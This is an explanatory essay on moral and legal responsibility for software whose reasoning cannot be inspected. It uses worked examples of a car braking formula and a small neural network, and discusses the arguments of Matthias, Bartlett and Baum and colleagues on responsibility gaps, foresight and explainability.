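# Whether Engineers Can Be Responsible for Software Whose Reasoning Cannot Be Audited

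## What can be inspected in a written program and in a neural model?

Responsibility for software covers who had the job of making a program work, who or what caused it to fail, who deserves blame, who has to explain the failure, and who pays for it. For most of the history of computing, engineers could approach all of these questions by examining the program. People wrote each line in a language that other people could read, and anyone who wanted to know why a line was there could look for its author and ask.

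A neural model's behaviour depends instead on numerical weights, which a computer adjusts until the model's outputs match a body of example data. No person chooses any single weight. Such models detect pedestrians in camera images, rank films for viewers and write computer programs, but often nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output.

One view is that engineers can be responsible for software only if its reasoning can be inspected, meaning that a competent outsider can read and challenge a record of why it does what it does. The opposing view is that engineers can be responsible without such a record if they test the software, document how they made it and answer for the decision to release it.

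The kind of software that failed determines much of what can be inspected. A program written by people has readable text and a human author for each line. A neural model running inside a product, such as the network that detects obstacles for a car, has neither, because the product runs directly on the model's weights. When a neural model writes a program, anyone who knows the programming language can read the text, but there is no programmer to ask what a line was for, and the weights that produced the text are as opaque as those of the obstacle detector.

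### One accident, five kinds of responsibility

Arguments about responsibility often shift between meanings of the word. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a reckless captain who lost his ship. In the version retold on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), the word refers at different points to the cause of the sinking, the captain's incompetence, his duties and his liability.

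Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a broken-down van in its lane. The software should start to brake 63 m from the van, but it starts at 33 m because a programmer at the manufacturer has deleted part of a formula. The driver is looking at his phone and does nothing. The car hits the van at about 19 m/s and injures the woman inside it.

Causal responsibility is the broadest of the senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) considers only whether something was a cause of an event, not whether it was the most important one. It suggests that a cause must be a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The deletion passes this test because it was enough to produce the crash together with the car's speed, the van's position and the driver's inattention, and those conditions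 were not enough without it. The van's breakdown and the phone also pass, so causal responsibility applies widely, and to things as readily as to people.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The programmer's task was to implement the braking formula, a colleague's was to review her changes, and a safety manager's was to decide whether the car was fit for the road. Porter and colleagues separate tasks from moral and legal duties. On their account, the braking software can have a task but no duties, since it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. For a role to be assigned fairly, they say, the duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A reviewer given ten minutes to check a thousand lines has a duty she can't achieve. Companies also make mistakes in assigning duties,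 and *What's my role?* (2024) lists some identified in earlier work, including duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. If the manufacturer never assigned anyone to compare changed formulas with the requirements, no reviewer was negligent, even though the crash has a cause.

Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguished six concepts of responsibility and described the links between them. On her account, as Philosophical Disquisitions summarises it, responsibility for an outcome comes from causal and role responsibility combined. An event has many causes, and a duty justifies singling out one person's contribution. Investigators of the crash would therefore spend their time on the programmer and the reviewer, and very little on whatever made the van break down.

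Blame requires more than causation. In *Responsibility*, Tognazzini (2013) imagines a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The guest's movement caused the breakage, but the angry host who asks who is responsible wants to know whose fault it was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person had a causal connection to the outcome that gave them some control over it, knew the possible consequences or was able to consider them, and was free to act otherwise. Porter and colleagues add that blame requires failing to meet a moral duty or a general standard of care.

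Small changes to the story of the crash can change whether the programmer is to blame. If she understood what the term was for and deleted it to stop the car from braking too early in a sales demonstration, she is plainly to blame. If a tool for combining two versions of the program dropped the term without showing her the change, she still helped cause the crash by pressing the button, but she did not know and could not reasonably have known that the term was gone. In the most common kind of case, which falls between these two, she was in a hurry and did not look up the requirement, and whether she is to blame depends on what she should have known.

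Accountability, the fourth sense, is a relationship between two parties. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum: the actor has an obligation to explain and justify conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. After the crash the manufacturer is the actor and the accident investigators are the forum. Nothing in the definition presupposes guilt. A manufacturer can give a full account, satisfy the investigators and go home with their approval, having been accountable throughout. Nor does openness suffice. A company that posts its source code on a website has told the public something, but Bovens denies that transparency alone amounts to accountability, because no particular body need ever examine what the company has published. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability"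 for deserving resentment or a demand for apology, which is closer to what blameworthiness means here.)

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or face a penalty. Under negligence law, the injured woman would have to show that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury fell within the scope of the duty. Strict liability removes part of that burden. The jurist Rüdiger Wilhelmi explained at a 2023 research seminar that a court applying strict liability does not need to define a duty at all (reported in Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues, *Accountable Software Systems*). The manufacturer may therefore have to pay for a defective car even if nobody who worked on it did anything blameworthy.

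Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, whereas *What's my role?* notes that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. These positions are closer than they sound, because even when an employer who pays for an employee's negligence did not cause the harm, the employee did. Porter and colleagues themselves describe vicarious liability as a way of attributing one party's wrong to another.

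In the case of the silent merging tool, the programmer helped cause the crash but is not to blame. The manufacturer must answer to the investigators and probably also pays. Whether anyone else is to blame depends on who chose the tool and who approved the release. If nobody is found to be to blame, but it seems that someone ought to be responsible, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Three things an auditor can examine

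These inquiries need different evidence, but the word "audit" is used for all of them. A system or process is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct and assess how a result came about. That can mean examining the computation that ran in the car, the way people produced the software, or the justification for putting it on the road.

The running computation is the sequence of steps from the sensor reading to the brake command. Samuel Judson and collaborators examine it by translating questions about a program's decisions into logic, which an automated solver then answers. An investigator of a car crash can ask what the program would have done if the other car had behaved differently, and use the answer to choose the next question.

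Auditors can do something similar for a system that contains neural models. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied film and product recommenders in which nine "routes" each propose items, another step merges the proposals, and a trained ranking model chooses the ten items on display. For one user, the film *Mary Poppins* did not appear. One route had never proposed the film, and switching off that route alone changed nothing. Switching off three other routes also left the film out, but switching off all four lifted it to sixth place. The route that had never proposed the film had been supplying votes to its competitors.

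In that recommender study, switching off one control at a time recovered only between 0.36% and 7.45% of the cases in which the fuller search found a control responsible. The fuller search did not require inspecting the trained models, because it reran the whole system with the same models and different control settings. An audit can therefore establish causal responsibility in a system with opaque parts, at least when there are few enough controls to try every combination. Li and colleagues had nine or ten, and they do not claim that the method scales to all the configurations of a commercial system. They also state that the result does not establish intent or liability.

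Records show how people produced the software: what the requirement was, who wrote or trained it, what data it was trained on, who reviewed it, and what changed between versions. Blame depends heavily on these records because they bear on what people knew and were free to do.

The justification for release can be good or bad independently of both. The car in the example would have hit a stationary target at any speed because its formula was missing the delay term, so a single test-track run would have exposed the fault. A safety manager who signed the release without such a test should have to account for that decision, even if she cannot read code and had no reason to doubt the programmer.

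| What the auditor examines | Program written by people | Neural model in a product | Program written by a neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running computation | Each step, line by line | Inputs, outputs and reruns; the steps between are arithmetic on weights | Each step, line by line |
| How people produced it | Requirement, author, reviewer, history of changes | Data, training objective, training records, versions | Request to the model, model version, human edits and review |
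| Justification for release | Tests, review, argument that the program is fit for its use | Tests and an argument that rests mostly on behaviour | Tests, review of the text, argument that the program is fit for its use |

### A braking rule that people wrote

The requirement in the example is that the car must start to brake while it still has room to stop. The programmer's team turned this into a formula. If v is the speed in metres per second, the car should brake when the distance to the obstacle, in metres, falls below

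1.5v + v²/12.

The first term is the distance the car travels in the 1.5 seconds before the brakes take hold. The second is the distance it then needs to stop at a deceleration of 6 m/s², using the standard expression of v² divided by twice the deceleration. At 20 m/s, the terms are 30 m and 33.3 m, for a total of 63.3 m.

Suppose the programmer now deletes the delay term, 1.5v. After a crash, a reviewer can work backwards from the car's log, which shows a speed of 20 m/s and a brake command at 33.3 m instead of the required 63.3 m. The 30 m shortfall is exactly 1.5 times the speed, which suggests that the delay term is missing. If the log also holds an earlier braking event at 10 m/s, the shortfall there is 15 m, which is the same ratio. The reviewer can then use the documents that link each requirement to its code to find the line responsible, which now compares the distance with v²/12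 alone. The version-control system, which stores every change to the program, shows the date of the deletion, the names of the programmer and the colleague who approved it, and the note "delay already added in sensor module".

The note is valuable because it records a reason that a reviewer can check. He opens the sensor module and finds that another team removed the delay two months earlier. The crash itself did not show that the programmer had a sensible but outdated reason for what she did. The question is now who should have told her.

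An outsider can also dispute the formula's assumptions, even where nobody made an error. The 12 in the second term assumes that the car brakes at 6 m/s². On a wet road it might manage only 4 m/s², in which case the term should be v²/8 and the safe distance at 20 m/s is 80 m. The critic can find this assumption in the formula without having met the team or seen the car.

Jonathan Bartlett had this kind of trace in mind when he argued, in Mind Matters' *When machine learning results in mishap*, that a programmer can demonstrate and justify the reasoning behind the code he writes. That is true of the braking example because somebody kept the requirement, the links and the note, but it is not true of written programs in general. In another of the talks that Könighofer and colleagues collected, Denis Merigoux and collaborators looked at the program that computes housing benefits in France, which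 dates from 1995 and is written in COBOL, an old business language. People wrote every line of it, yet Merigoux calls it unreadable. Two sets of specifications, written by different groups, separate the law from the code. The agency's public summary condenses some 300 pages into two. Senior caseworkers roughly understood how the calculation worked but could not connect its behaviour to the law. Merigoux argues that without that connection, a person cannot contest a decision or find an error.

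The reasoning behind a human-written program can be inspected only if people write it down and keep it linked to the relevant lines of code. Formal traceability rules in some industries try to enforce this.

### The same rule, fitted to data

Suppose that the engineers had no formula, only recordings from a test track of how much distance the car needed at various speeds. They could fit a very small neural network to the recordings:

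estimated distance = 2.5·max(0, v) + 3·max(0, v − 12).

The expression max(0, x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The second part of the network therefore adds nothing until the car passes 12 m/s, and then adds 3 m for each additional m/s. The 2.5 and the 3 are weights. Training would normally set the 12 as well, but holding it fixed keeps the arithmetic short.

Three recordings are enough to produce these weights: 0 m at a standstill, 30 m at 12 m/s and 162 m at 36 m/s. Training starts from arbitrary values, such as zero for both weights. At 36 m/s the network then estimates 0 m, which is 162 m too low. The training program corrects each weight in proportion to the error and to the number the weight multiplies, here 36 for the first weight and 24 for the second. With a step size of 0.0001, the first weight rises by 0.0001 × 162 × 36, or about 0.58, and the second by 0.0001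 × 162 × 24, or about 0.39. The recording at 12 m/s changes only the first weight, because the second multiplies zero at that speed. After about two thousand passes through the recordings, the weights settle at 2.5 and 3, which give no error on any of the three.

Engineers call this procedure gradient descent, and refined versions of it also set the weights of very large networks. The main complication in those networks is the many layers of arithmetic between a weight and the output. The training program has to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error through all the layers that follow.

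At speeds up to 36 m/s, or about 130 km/h, the network's distance equals or exceeds the rule's, so the car brakes at the right moment or somewhat early. Up to 12 m/s the difference is v(12 − v)/12 metres, which is never more than 3. From 12 to 36 m/s it is (v − 12)(36 − v)/12 metres, with a maximum of 12 m at 24 m/s. At 20 m/s, for example, the car brakes at 74 m where the rule gives 63.3 m. Above 36 m/s the network's distance is shorter than the rule's. At 40 m/s the network gives 184 m and the rule gives 193.3 m, and a car that relied on the network would hit the van at about 10.6 m/s.

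The algebra fully explains the failure. The rule curves upwards, while the network consists of straight pieces. A straight line through two points on such a curve lies above the curve between them and below it past the second point. Both the safe margin and the danger come from where the three recordings happen to lie.

The weights do not contain the reaction time. The first weight, 2.5, combines the 1.5-second delay with the average effect of the braking term between 0 and 12 m/s. A car with a one-second delay and weaker brakes, which slow it at only 4 m/s², also needs 30 m to stop from 12 m/s, so training on its recordings would yield the same first weight. Someone who knows the rule can separate the 2.5 into its two parts, but someone who has only the network cannot tell which of the two cars it came from.

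The programmer's mistake would be harder to find in the network. If the engineers had started the clock too late on the test track and so left the delay out of the recordings, the distances would have been 12 m at 12 m/s and 108 m at 36 m/s, and training would have produced the weights 1 and 3. A reviewer who opened that network would find two weights, exactly as before, with no missing term, no deleted line in the history and no note attached to either weight. He could discover the fault only by comparing the network's outputs with the requirement. He could then trace it to the recordings and the people who made them.

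Anyone with school algebra can read the toy network, because it has one input and two weights, and the expressions above determine its behaviour at every possible speed. A network that works from camera images can't be read this way. Bartlett calculates that a single high-definition frame can take about 10 to the power of 14,981,179 different forms (two million pixels, each with some 16.8 million possible colours), so his imaginary supplier's million training images cover a tiny fraction of them. Each max(0, x) in the network is either on or off, so a thousand of them allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, each with its own formula. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take nearly 32 years, and each weight, like the toy's 2.5, would be meaningless without the others.

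Bartlett concludes that the chance of interpreting a model falls close to zero as the number of inputs grows, but he offers no measurements to support this. The arithmetic shows only that a large network can't be read completely, as the toy example can. Partial explanations of what a large network does may still be possible, and how far they can be trusted is an empirical question.

### What is left when nobody can read the weights

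Bartlett also writes that a programmer who uses machine learning has no control over the result. The toy network suggests that this goes too far. Its failure at 40 m/s follows from someone's decision about which speeds to drive on the test track. An auditor can find that decision without looking at the weights, because the data contain no recordings above 36 m/s. An engineer who released the car for faster roads would have to explain why.

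The training objective, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, can be inspected in the same way. A common choice is the squared error, which penalizes braking 10 m too late and 10 m too early equally. This made no difference with three recordings and two weights, because the network could match all three. With recordings at every speed it could not match them all, and minimizing the squared error would allow some late braking in exchange for less early braking at other speeds. No braking engineer should want that trade. Whoever chose the objective can explain why, and others can challenge the choice.

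Training records hold the starting values, the step size, the number of passes and any discarded runs. For the toy model, an outsider can use them to repeat the training and get 2.5 and 3. Version records establish which weights were in the car on the day of the crash, but comparing two versions of the weights is far less informative than comparing two versions of a written program. The auditor learns that 2.5 became 2.4. He may also find a note that the team retrained the model on winter data, which explains the retraining but doesn't explain the change in that weight. Test records list the speeds, roads and weather that someone thought to check, and a test at 40 m/s would have caught the fault.

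These materials would change the conversation that Bartlett imagines after a crash caused by a trained steering system. The driver says he trusted an expensive car. The carmaker blames its supplier. The supplier says it trained the system on a million images and that it passed every test. The firm behind the learning software promises correct behaviour only on the training data, though training often leaves some errors even there. An investigator with the records could ask the supplier which images and tests it used and who decided that they were enough. The answers would help determine whether the supplier did its job and whether anyone there deserves blame.

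The investigator could establish that the supplier collected its images carefully, chose a sensible objective and tested widely, and still be unable to say why the system steered into this particular car. When a model has a single input, an auditor can easily see that 40 lies outside the range from 0 to 36. Camera images are harder to check because almost every frame is new in some respect, and the auditor cannot tell from the data which differences affect the network's output.

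When a neural model has written the program, a reviewer can still trace a failure to a line of code but may not be able to find out why the line was written that way. Suppose an engineer asks a model for the braking function and receives a line that compares the distance with v²/12, without the delay. As in the first trace, the reviewer can connect the 30 m shortfall to the missing term and the line to its requirement. The history then shows which engineer accepted the code. She can explain why she accepted it, and perhaps what she asked for, but she may never have known why the term is missing. The model will produce a reason if she asks for one, but that text comes from the same weights as the faulty line, and nothing in it guarantees that it describes how the line was produced.

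## Why might responsibility need reasoning that can be inspected?

The programmer whose merging tool silently dropped part of the braking formula has two excuses. She did not choose the deletion, and she could not reasonably have known about it. The first excuse rests on the control condition, under which people are morally responsible only for what was suitably under their control. The second rests on the epistemic condition, under which they are responsible only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Rudy-Hiller notes in *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2022) that philosophers usually treat the two conditions as each necessary and together sufficient. Both conditions go back to Aristotle. Coeckelbergh applies them to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019).

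Engineers who train a neural model might have two excuses for almost anything it does. Nobody chose its weights, and often nobody can predict what they will produce. If these excuses are valid, there could be nobody to blame for a harmful output.

### Control over a machine that learns

The computer scientist Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for this situation. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues in roughly five steps:

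1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer hands control to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator answers for a machine that behaves as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not.
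3. When a machine learns, neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
5. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler programs cannot do jobs such as planetary exploration and automated medical diagnosis.

Matthias concludes that blaming anyone would be unjust for a growing class of harms. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he means this to cover liability too. He illustrates the second step with a candle. Someone who burns down his own house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

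Inspection matters to the third step, which Matthias supports with a history of programming. Traditionally, a programmer writes every statement and can explain how the algorithm works, and an observer can check the explanation. Expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored if-then rules, reduce this control because the programmer no longer decides the order in which the computer applies the rules. But people can still read and correct the rules. A neural network has no list of what it has learned. Testers can give it inputs and watch the outputs, but they cannot look up what it contains or, more importantly in Matthias's view, what is missing from it.

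Two other techniques further distance the programmer from the system's behavior. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, often while it is already in service. In genetic programming, a computer generates many candidate programs, then keeps and recombines the successful ones, producing a program that nobody wrote. Matthias says the programmer's role changes "from coder to creator of software organisms".

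He overstates the case when he claims that people can always identify, isolate and fix the errors in a traditional, written program. The experience of caseworkers who depend on France's COBOL housing-benefit program suggests otherwise. But his comparison needs only the weaker claim that people can read and correct written rules if someone has kept them readable.

Matthias's main examples are a Mars rover and a lift. In the first rover story, a technician on Earth steers the rover by remote control. A sandstorm obscures the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. In the second story, the rover steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to judge similar-looking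 ground. It also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable, that he implemented it correctly, and that the fatal decision relied on data the rover collected after landing.

A lift in an office tower learns the building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, with serious consequences. The manufacturer says that the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. It may be possible to prove that the learning method will eventually minimize the average wait, but that would not rule out a long wait on a particular day, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

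The lift is a weaker example than it looks, because the manufacturer could have added a written rule to send the next available car to anyone who had waited five minutes. The network could keep learning within that limit, and nobody would need to read its weights to know that a working lift would not ignore a call for half an hour. People can control an outcome without controlling or understanding every step that leads to it. The rover is a harder case, because nobody knew how to write a rule for recognizing a dangerous hole in a picture.

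The two rover stories also raise a difficulty for Matthias. Nobody is responsible in either, yet he treats the first as an ordinary accident and the second as a responsibility gap. A gap exists only if someone *ought* to be responsible, so he needs a reason why someone ought to be responsible for the second loss but not the first. He points out that learning machines will be everywhere and that blameless losses will therefore become common. That is a good reason to worry about who pays for the losses, but less clearly a reason to think that anyone deserves blame for them.

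### If the machine stops learning before its release

Matthias's argument relies heavily on the machine changing after it leaves the manufacturer, as it does in the rover and lift examples. Matthias excuses the rover's programmer because the decisive data came from Mars. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) again describes the problem as one of machines that "learn during operation".

Many neural models do not change in this way. The small braking network, for example, has the same weights on the day of a crash as when it left the factory. Its failure at high speed was present from the start, and anyone could have triggered it on demand, so the engineers cannot say that the car learned it from its owner. Matthias himself accepts that people can probe a network with test inputs once its training is over, but he says that even this indirect check fails for a network that keeps learning,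 because its contents keep changing.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies where no senior pathologist is available. It seems not to learn after release. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in exchange. Matthias excuses the programmer for a false alarm on the grounds that he did his best and the system's limits were known in advance. This excuse is plausible, but it doesn't depend on a loss of control. The programmer chose which error to make more likely and can say why. If the choice was a good one, he is blameless for the same reason that a surgeon is blameless when a sensible operation goes badly.

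For a model with fixed weights, then, the third step of the argument has to be supported differently, by showing that the model will encounter so many different situations that no feasible amount of testing could reveal how it will behave. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the gap for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, purely in terms of missing control and foresight, without mentioning learning after release. That version covers far more software, but whether it holds for a given system depends on how unpredictable that system is.

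### Foreseeing a kind of failure

Engineers often know roughly how frequently a system will fail, but not when. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He says that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, this does not rule out errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible.

Suppose a carmaker's tests show that its obstacle detector misses one broken-down vehicle in 100,000, and that the cars it is about to sell will pass 20 million broken-down vehicles a year. The carmaker should expect about 200 misses a year. If the misses are independent, the number will fall between about 170 and 230 in most years. Nobody can predict which car will miss which vehicle, but the engineer who approves the release can be almost certain that some will. It would be odd if she escaped all responsibility for these misses because she could not have predicted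 any particular one.

Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must be able to foresee a consequence to be responsible for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require that the specific consequence was foreseeable, while others, including John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, require only that its general type was. The encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who does not prepare for class and then answers an important question wrongly. She could not have foreseen that question, but she could have foreseen that she might mislead her students, and most people would think that is enough to blame her.

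The second view also has a problem, which is how broad the type may be. Every engineer can foresee that her software might do something bad, but this can't make her blameworthy for whatever it does. "Brakes too late for stationary vehicles above 36 m/s" is narrow enough to act on, because an engineer who foresees it can run more tests at high speed or limit the speed at which the system operates. Inspection is one way to discover such narrow types of failure. Anyone who reads the two-weight network can see that it will brake late at high speeds. With a network that works from camera images, engineers have to find the types by testing, and they will mostly find the ones they thought to look for. They may know the overall failure rate well without knowing which kinds of situation produce the failures.

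Requiring foresight of the particular failure would also excuse people whom Matthias wants to blame. The programmer who deleted the delay term in a hurry did not foresee the crash, and neither does nearly anyone who writes a bug foresee the failure it causes. Yet Matthias says that the programmer of a conventional program can rightly be held responsible for any misbehaviour. He must therefore think it is enough that the programmer could have found the error. In that case he should apply the same standard to people who train networks, and ask what competent testing would have revealed.

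Even "could have found" may be too loose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Daniel Miller's objection that a person can blamelessly fail to foresee something foreseeable. If blameless ignorance excuses, she is not to blame for what follows. An investigator would then have to look for an earlier fault, such as skipping a test the engineer knew she ought to run. Philosophers call this tracing. Vargas objects that many apparently good cases of tracing fail because the person could not foresee the later harm at the earlier time either. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that a closer look at the epistemic condition makes the problem much less serious. For engineers, a good deal depends on records, because a dated test plan with the high-speed tests crossed out is strong evidence of what someone knew.

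Requiring people to foresee each act is even less reasonable when they use AI agents. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a researcher whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour and sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She delegated the work so that she would not have to control each message, so a theory that requires such control will find a responsibility gap "by construction". They suggest asking instead whether she took adequate precautions against that type of harm. On their view, even if she did, she owes the wronged colleague an explanation, though she may not deserve blame.

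Knowing the rate does not by itself make anyone blameworthy. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era* (2022) contains the objection that a decision to risk a bad outcome may not be enough for genuine moral responsibility if the decision was justified and neither negligent nor reckless. The engineer who accepted 200 misses probably did the right thing if human drivers would have hit 2,000 of those 20 million vehicles, but probably did not if a cheap second sensor would have reduced the misses to 10.

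Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude from similar considerations that there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless, or someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame for it. They think the real problem is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. This approach fits the car well, because the carmaker can count the misses and compare them with those of human drivers. But people who suffer discrimination may reasonably want more than an assurance that it happens at an acceptable rate.

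### Justifying the choices in a program

Jonathan Bartlett's argument in Mind Matters is about justification. He limits it to moral culpability, as distinct from legal liability.

With ordinary machines, responsibility can be traced through a chain of people. The operator is responsible for the settings, the surroundings and the safety precautions. If the operator followed the correct procedures and the machine was working within its intended conditions, the next to consider are the engineers who designed it, or the factory if it ignored their tolerances. When a part bought from a supplier breaks, its maker is responsible if the engineers used it according to its specification; otherwise the engineers are. Engineers don't have to anticipate every situation, but once they learn of a failure, they have to correct the machine or its documentation for that situation and all reasonably similar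 ones.

Bartlett thinks that machine learning breaks this chain. A programmer who trains a model can't justify how it works the way he could his own code, because he only specifies which outputs he wants for which inputs. In Bartlett's words, he is "abdicating his role in making choices". He also doesn't know in advance how the model will perform in conditions that differ from its training data. An explanation after a crash comes too late, because he needed to know this before he sold the system.

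This is why the driver, the carmaker, the steering supplier and the maker of the learning tool all seem blameless in the crash Bartlett imagines. He finds the supplier's position "murkier" than the others', but argues against faulting it for using too few images, because no achievable number would be enough.

The answer is clearer under his own rule about bought-in parts. The toolmaker promised correct behaviour only on the training data. The supplier went outside that specification when it used the tool to build a steering system for public roads, where almost every image would be new, so the supplier's engineers are responsible. If no amount of data would have been enough, the supplier had a reason not to sell the system, and it is hard to see how that could also excuse it. The carmaker may share the responsibility if it never asked what the supplier's guarantee covered. The driver has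 the best defence of the four, having had no means of finding out.

Bartlett ends up close to this position. He says that people cannot permanently waive their culpability for the things they create, so where moral responsibility is important, developers should use only interpretable models, meaning ones that they can adequately describe and understand. The learning algorithm is then a productivity tool, and the developer has to validate what it produces. He also argues that manufacturers should label any product that contains an uninterpretable model, and that nobody should rely on such a product where moral responsibility matters. Bartlett and Matthias both start from the programmer's loss of control, but Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, whereas Bartlett wants to give up the opaque ones wherever moral responsibility matters.

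The weak point in Bartlett's argument is the step from saying that nobody can justify the choices inside a component to saying that nobody can justify relying on it. Nobody chooses the position of each fibre in a brake pad, but engineers justify relying on the pad by testing how much heat it survives and how many miles it lasts. Bartlett accepts this, and says that most failures of physical systems are foreseeable because their tolerances are known. But a pad's expected life is a statistical fact about pads, of the kind that Matthias refuses to accept for lifts. If such a fact can justify relying on a pad, it is not obvious why a measured error rate could never justify relying on a model.

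Bartlett's best answer is that heat and mileage are simple quantities. A pad that survives 500 °C and 600 °C will very probably survive 550 °C, but engineers have no comparable way to tell which pictures lie "between" two that a network handled correctly. This is a serious reason to doubt some test results. However, it makes the need for interpretability depend on how well engineers can measure a model's tolerances, which will differ between a model with five inputs and one with two million pixels.

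### Knowing what one is deciding

The third argument is about people who take advice from software. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the epistemic condition. By responsibility they mean deserving praise or blame, and they reason as follows:

1. When software contributes to a serious wrong, it is desirable that someone can properly be blamed.
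2. The developers and buyers of the software often cannot be.
3. The decision should therefore often belong to a person who receives the software's recommendation and can reject it.
4. That person is directly responsible only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the relevant descriptions.
5. Without an explanation of the recommendation, she often isn't.

To illustrate "under the relevant descriptions", suppose someone flips a light switch and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. "Turning on the light" and "electrocuting the neighbour" describe the same action, but she was in a position to know only that the first description applied, so she is not directly responsible for the action under the second.

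The paper's main case concerns Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a management job. A hiring system recommends rejecting her because it is biased against Black women. The system is accredited, and Herbert justifiably believes it has no such bias. He rejects April. He knows he is rejecting an applicant but has no way to know he is discriminating against her. The paper argues that he is therefore not responsible for discriminating.

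They give two reasons for wanting someone to blame. First, a manager who might be blamed has an incentive to be careful. Second, April has a claim to justice. They compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible for what happened to April, the two women are in the same moral position, even though many people set up and used the system that harmed April and nobody did anything to Berta. Matthias's rover stories lacked this second reason, because the loss of a rover wrongs nobody, whereas April seems entitled to an apology from someone. They admit that this is debatable, since an honest explanation from someone who regrets the decision might be enough.

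If an explanation showed that the system had marked April down for her race, Herbert would know that following its advice meant discriminating against her. Often the bias is less direct, and the system uses her college, hobbies and postcode. If the explanation listed these, Herbert might notice that the college is a historically Black one. He would then have reason to suspect bias, though he couldn't be certain, and could check how the system ranks similar candidates.

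In a second, harder version of the case, Herbert has read the applications and put April in his top three. She has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased or faulty, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which explanation is true, and his own reasons for choosing April are good but not conclusive. Baum and colleagues argue that whatever he decides, his choice is arbitrary, because he cannot judge whether it serves his aim of finding the best candidate.

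The authors argue that Herbert needs the system's reasons even if they rarely disagree. There is no point in having a system that is useful only when it agrees with him, and if it is supposed to change his mind, he needs its reasons to know when it should.

The explanation also has to show which pieces of information counted, in which direction and how strongly. Herbert and the system may differ over a fact, such as how many years April has worked, or over how a fact should count. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. In the system's ranking, the bribe cancels the value of the degree and also counts against April's integrity. Herbert, who has low moral character in this version, agrees that the degree is now worthless but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If the system reported only that it would have recommended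 April had there been no bribe, he could not tell whether the bribe had cancelled a reason in her favour, supplied a reason against her, or both. The explanation must also identify the information that actually contributed to the output, because a merely plausible story would not help him tell.

### The user's responsibility and the engineer's

All of this is about the person who uses the system. In *That wasn't me!*, co-author Schmidt's plain-language version of the paper's argument, the people held accountable are the recruiters who follow a recommendation although they understand its moral significance. Engineers appear mainly in the second premise, as people who often cannot be blamed.

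Baum and colleagues give three grounds for that premise. First, so many people contribute to a system that it may be impossible to single one out. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, similarly notes that agency is diluted in large design teams and that designers are causally distant from outcomes. Second, developers may be unable to foresee a particular biased output, especially when their data do not record the relevant characteristic. Third, the system may be the least biased that anyone could build, in which case its developers did nothing wrong even if it still fails some applicants.

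None of these grounds excuses engineers in general. The first is often a failure to assign duties, which a company can correct. The second fails if the developers could have run the obvious check and did not. The third requires evidence that they looked for a better system. The paper leaves room for blaming developers who should have done more, and points out that a user who receives explanations is well placed to notice that the developers sold a faulty product. An engineer who wants Herbert to take responsibility also has to give him what he needs to do so. If she sells him a ranking without reasons, a contract that makes him answerable for every decision shifts the blame only formally.

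The argument does not apply to automatic emergency braking, where nobody has time to read an explanation. Baum and colleagues accept that it may be right to use autonomous vehicles where they prove clearly safer than human drivers, and to leave the responsibility gap open. They say the same of film recommendations, because too little is at stake.

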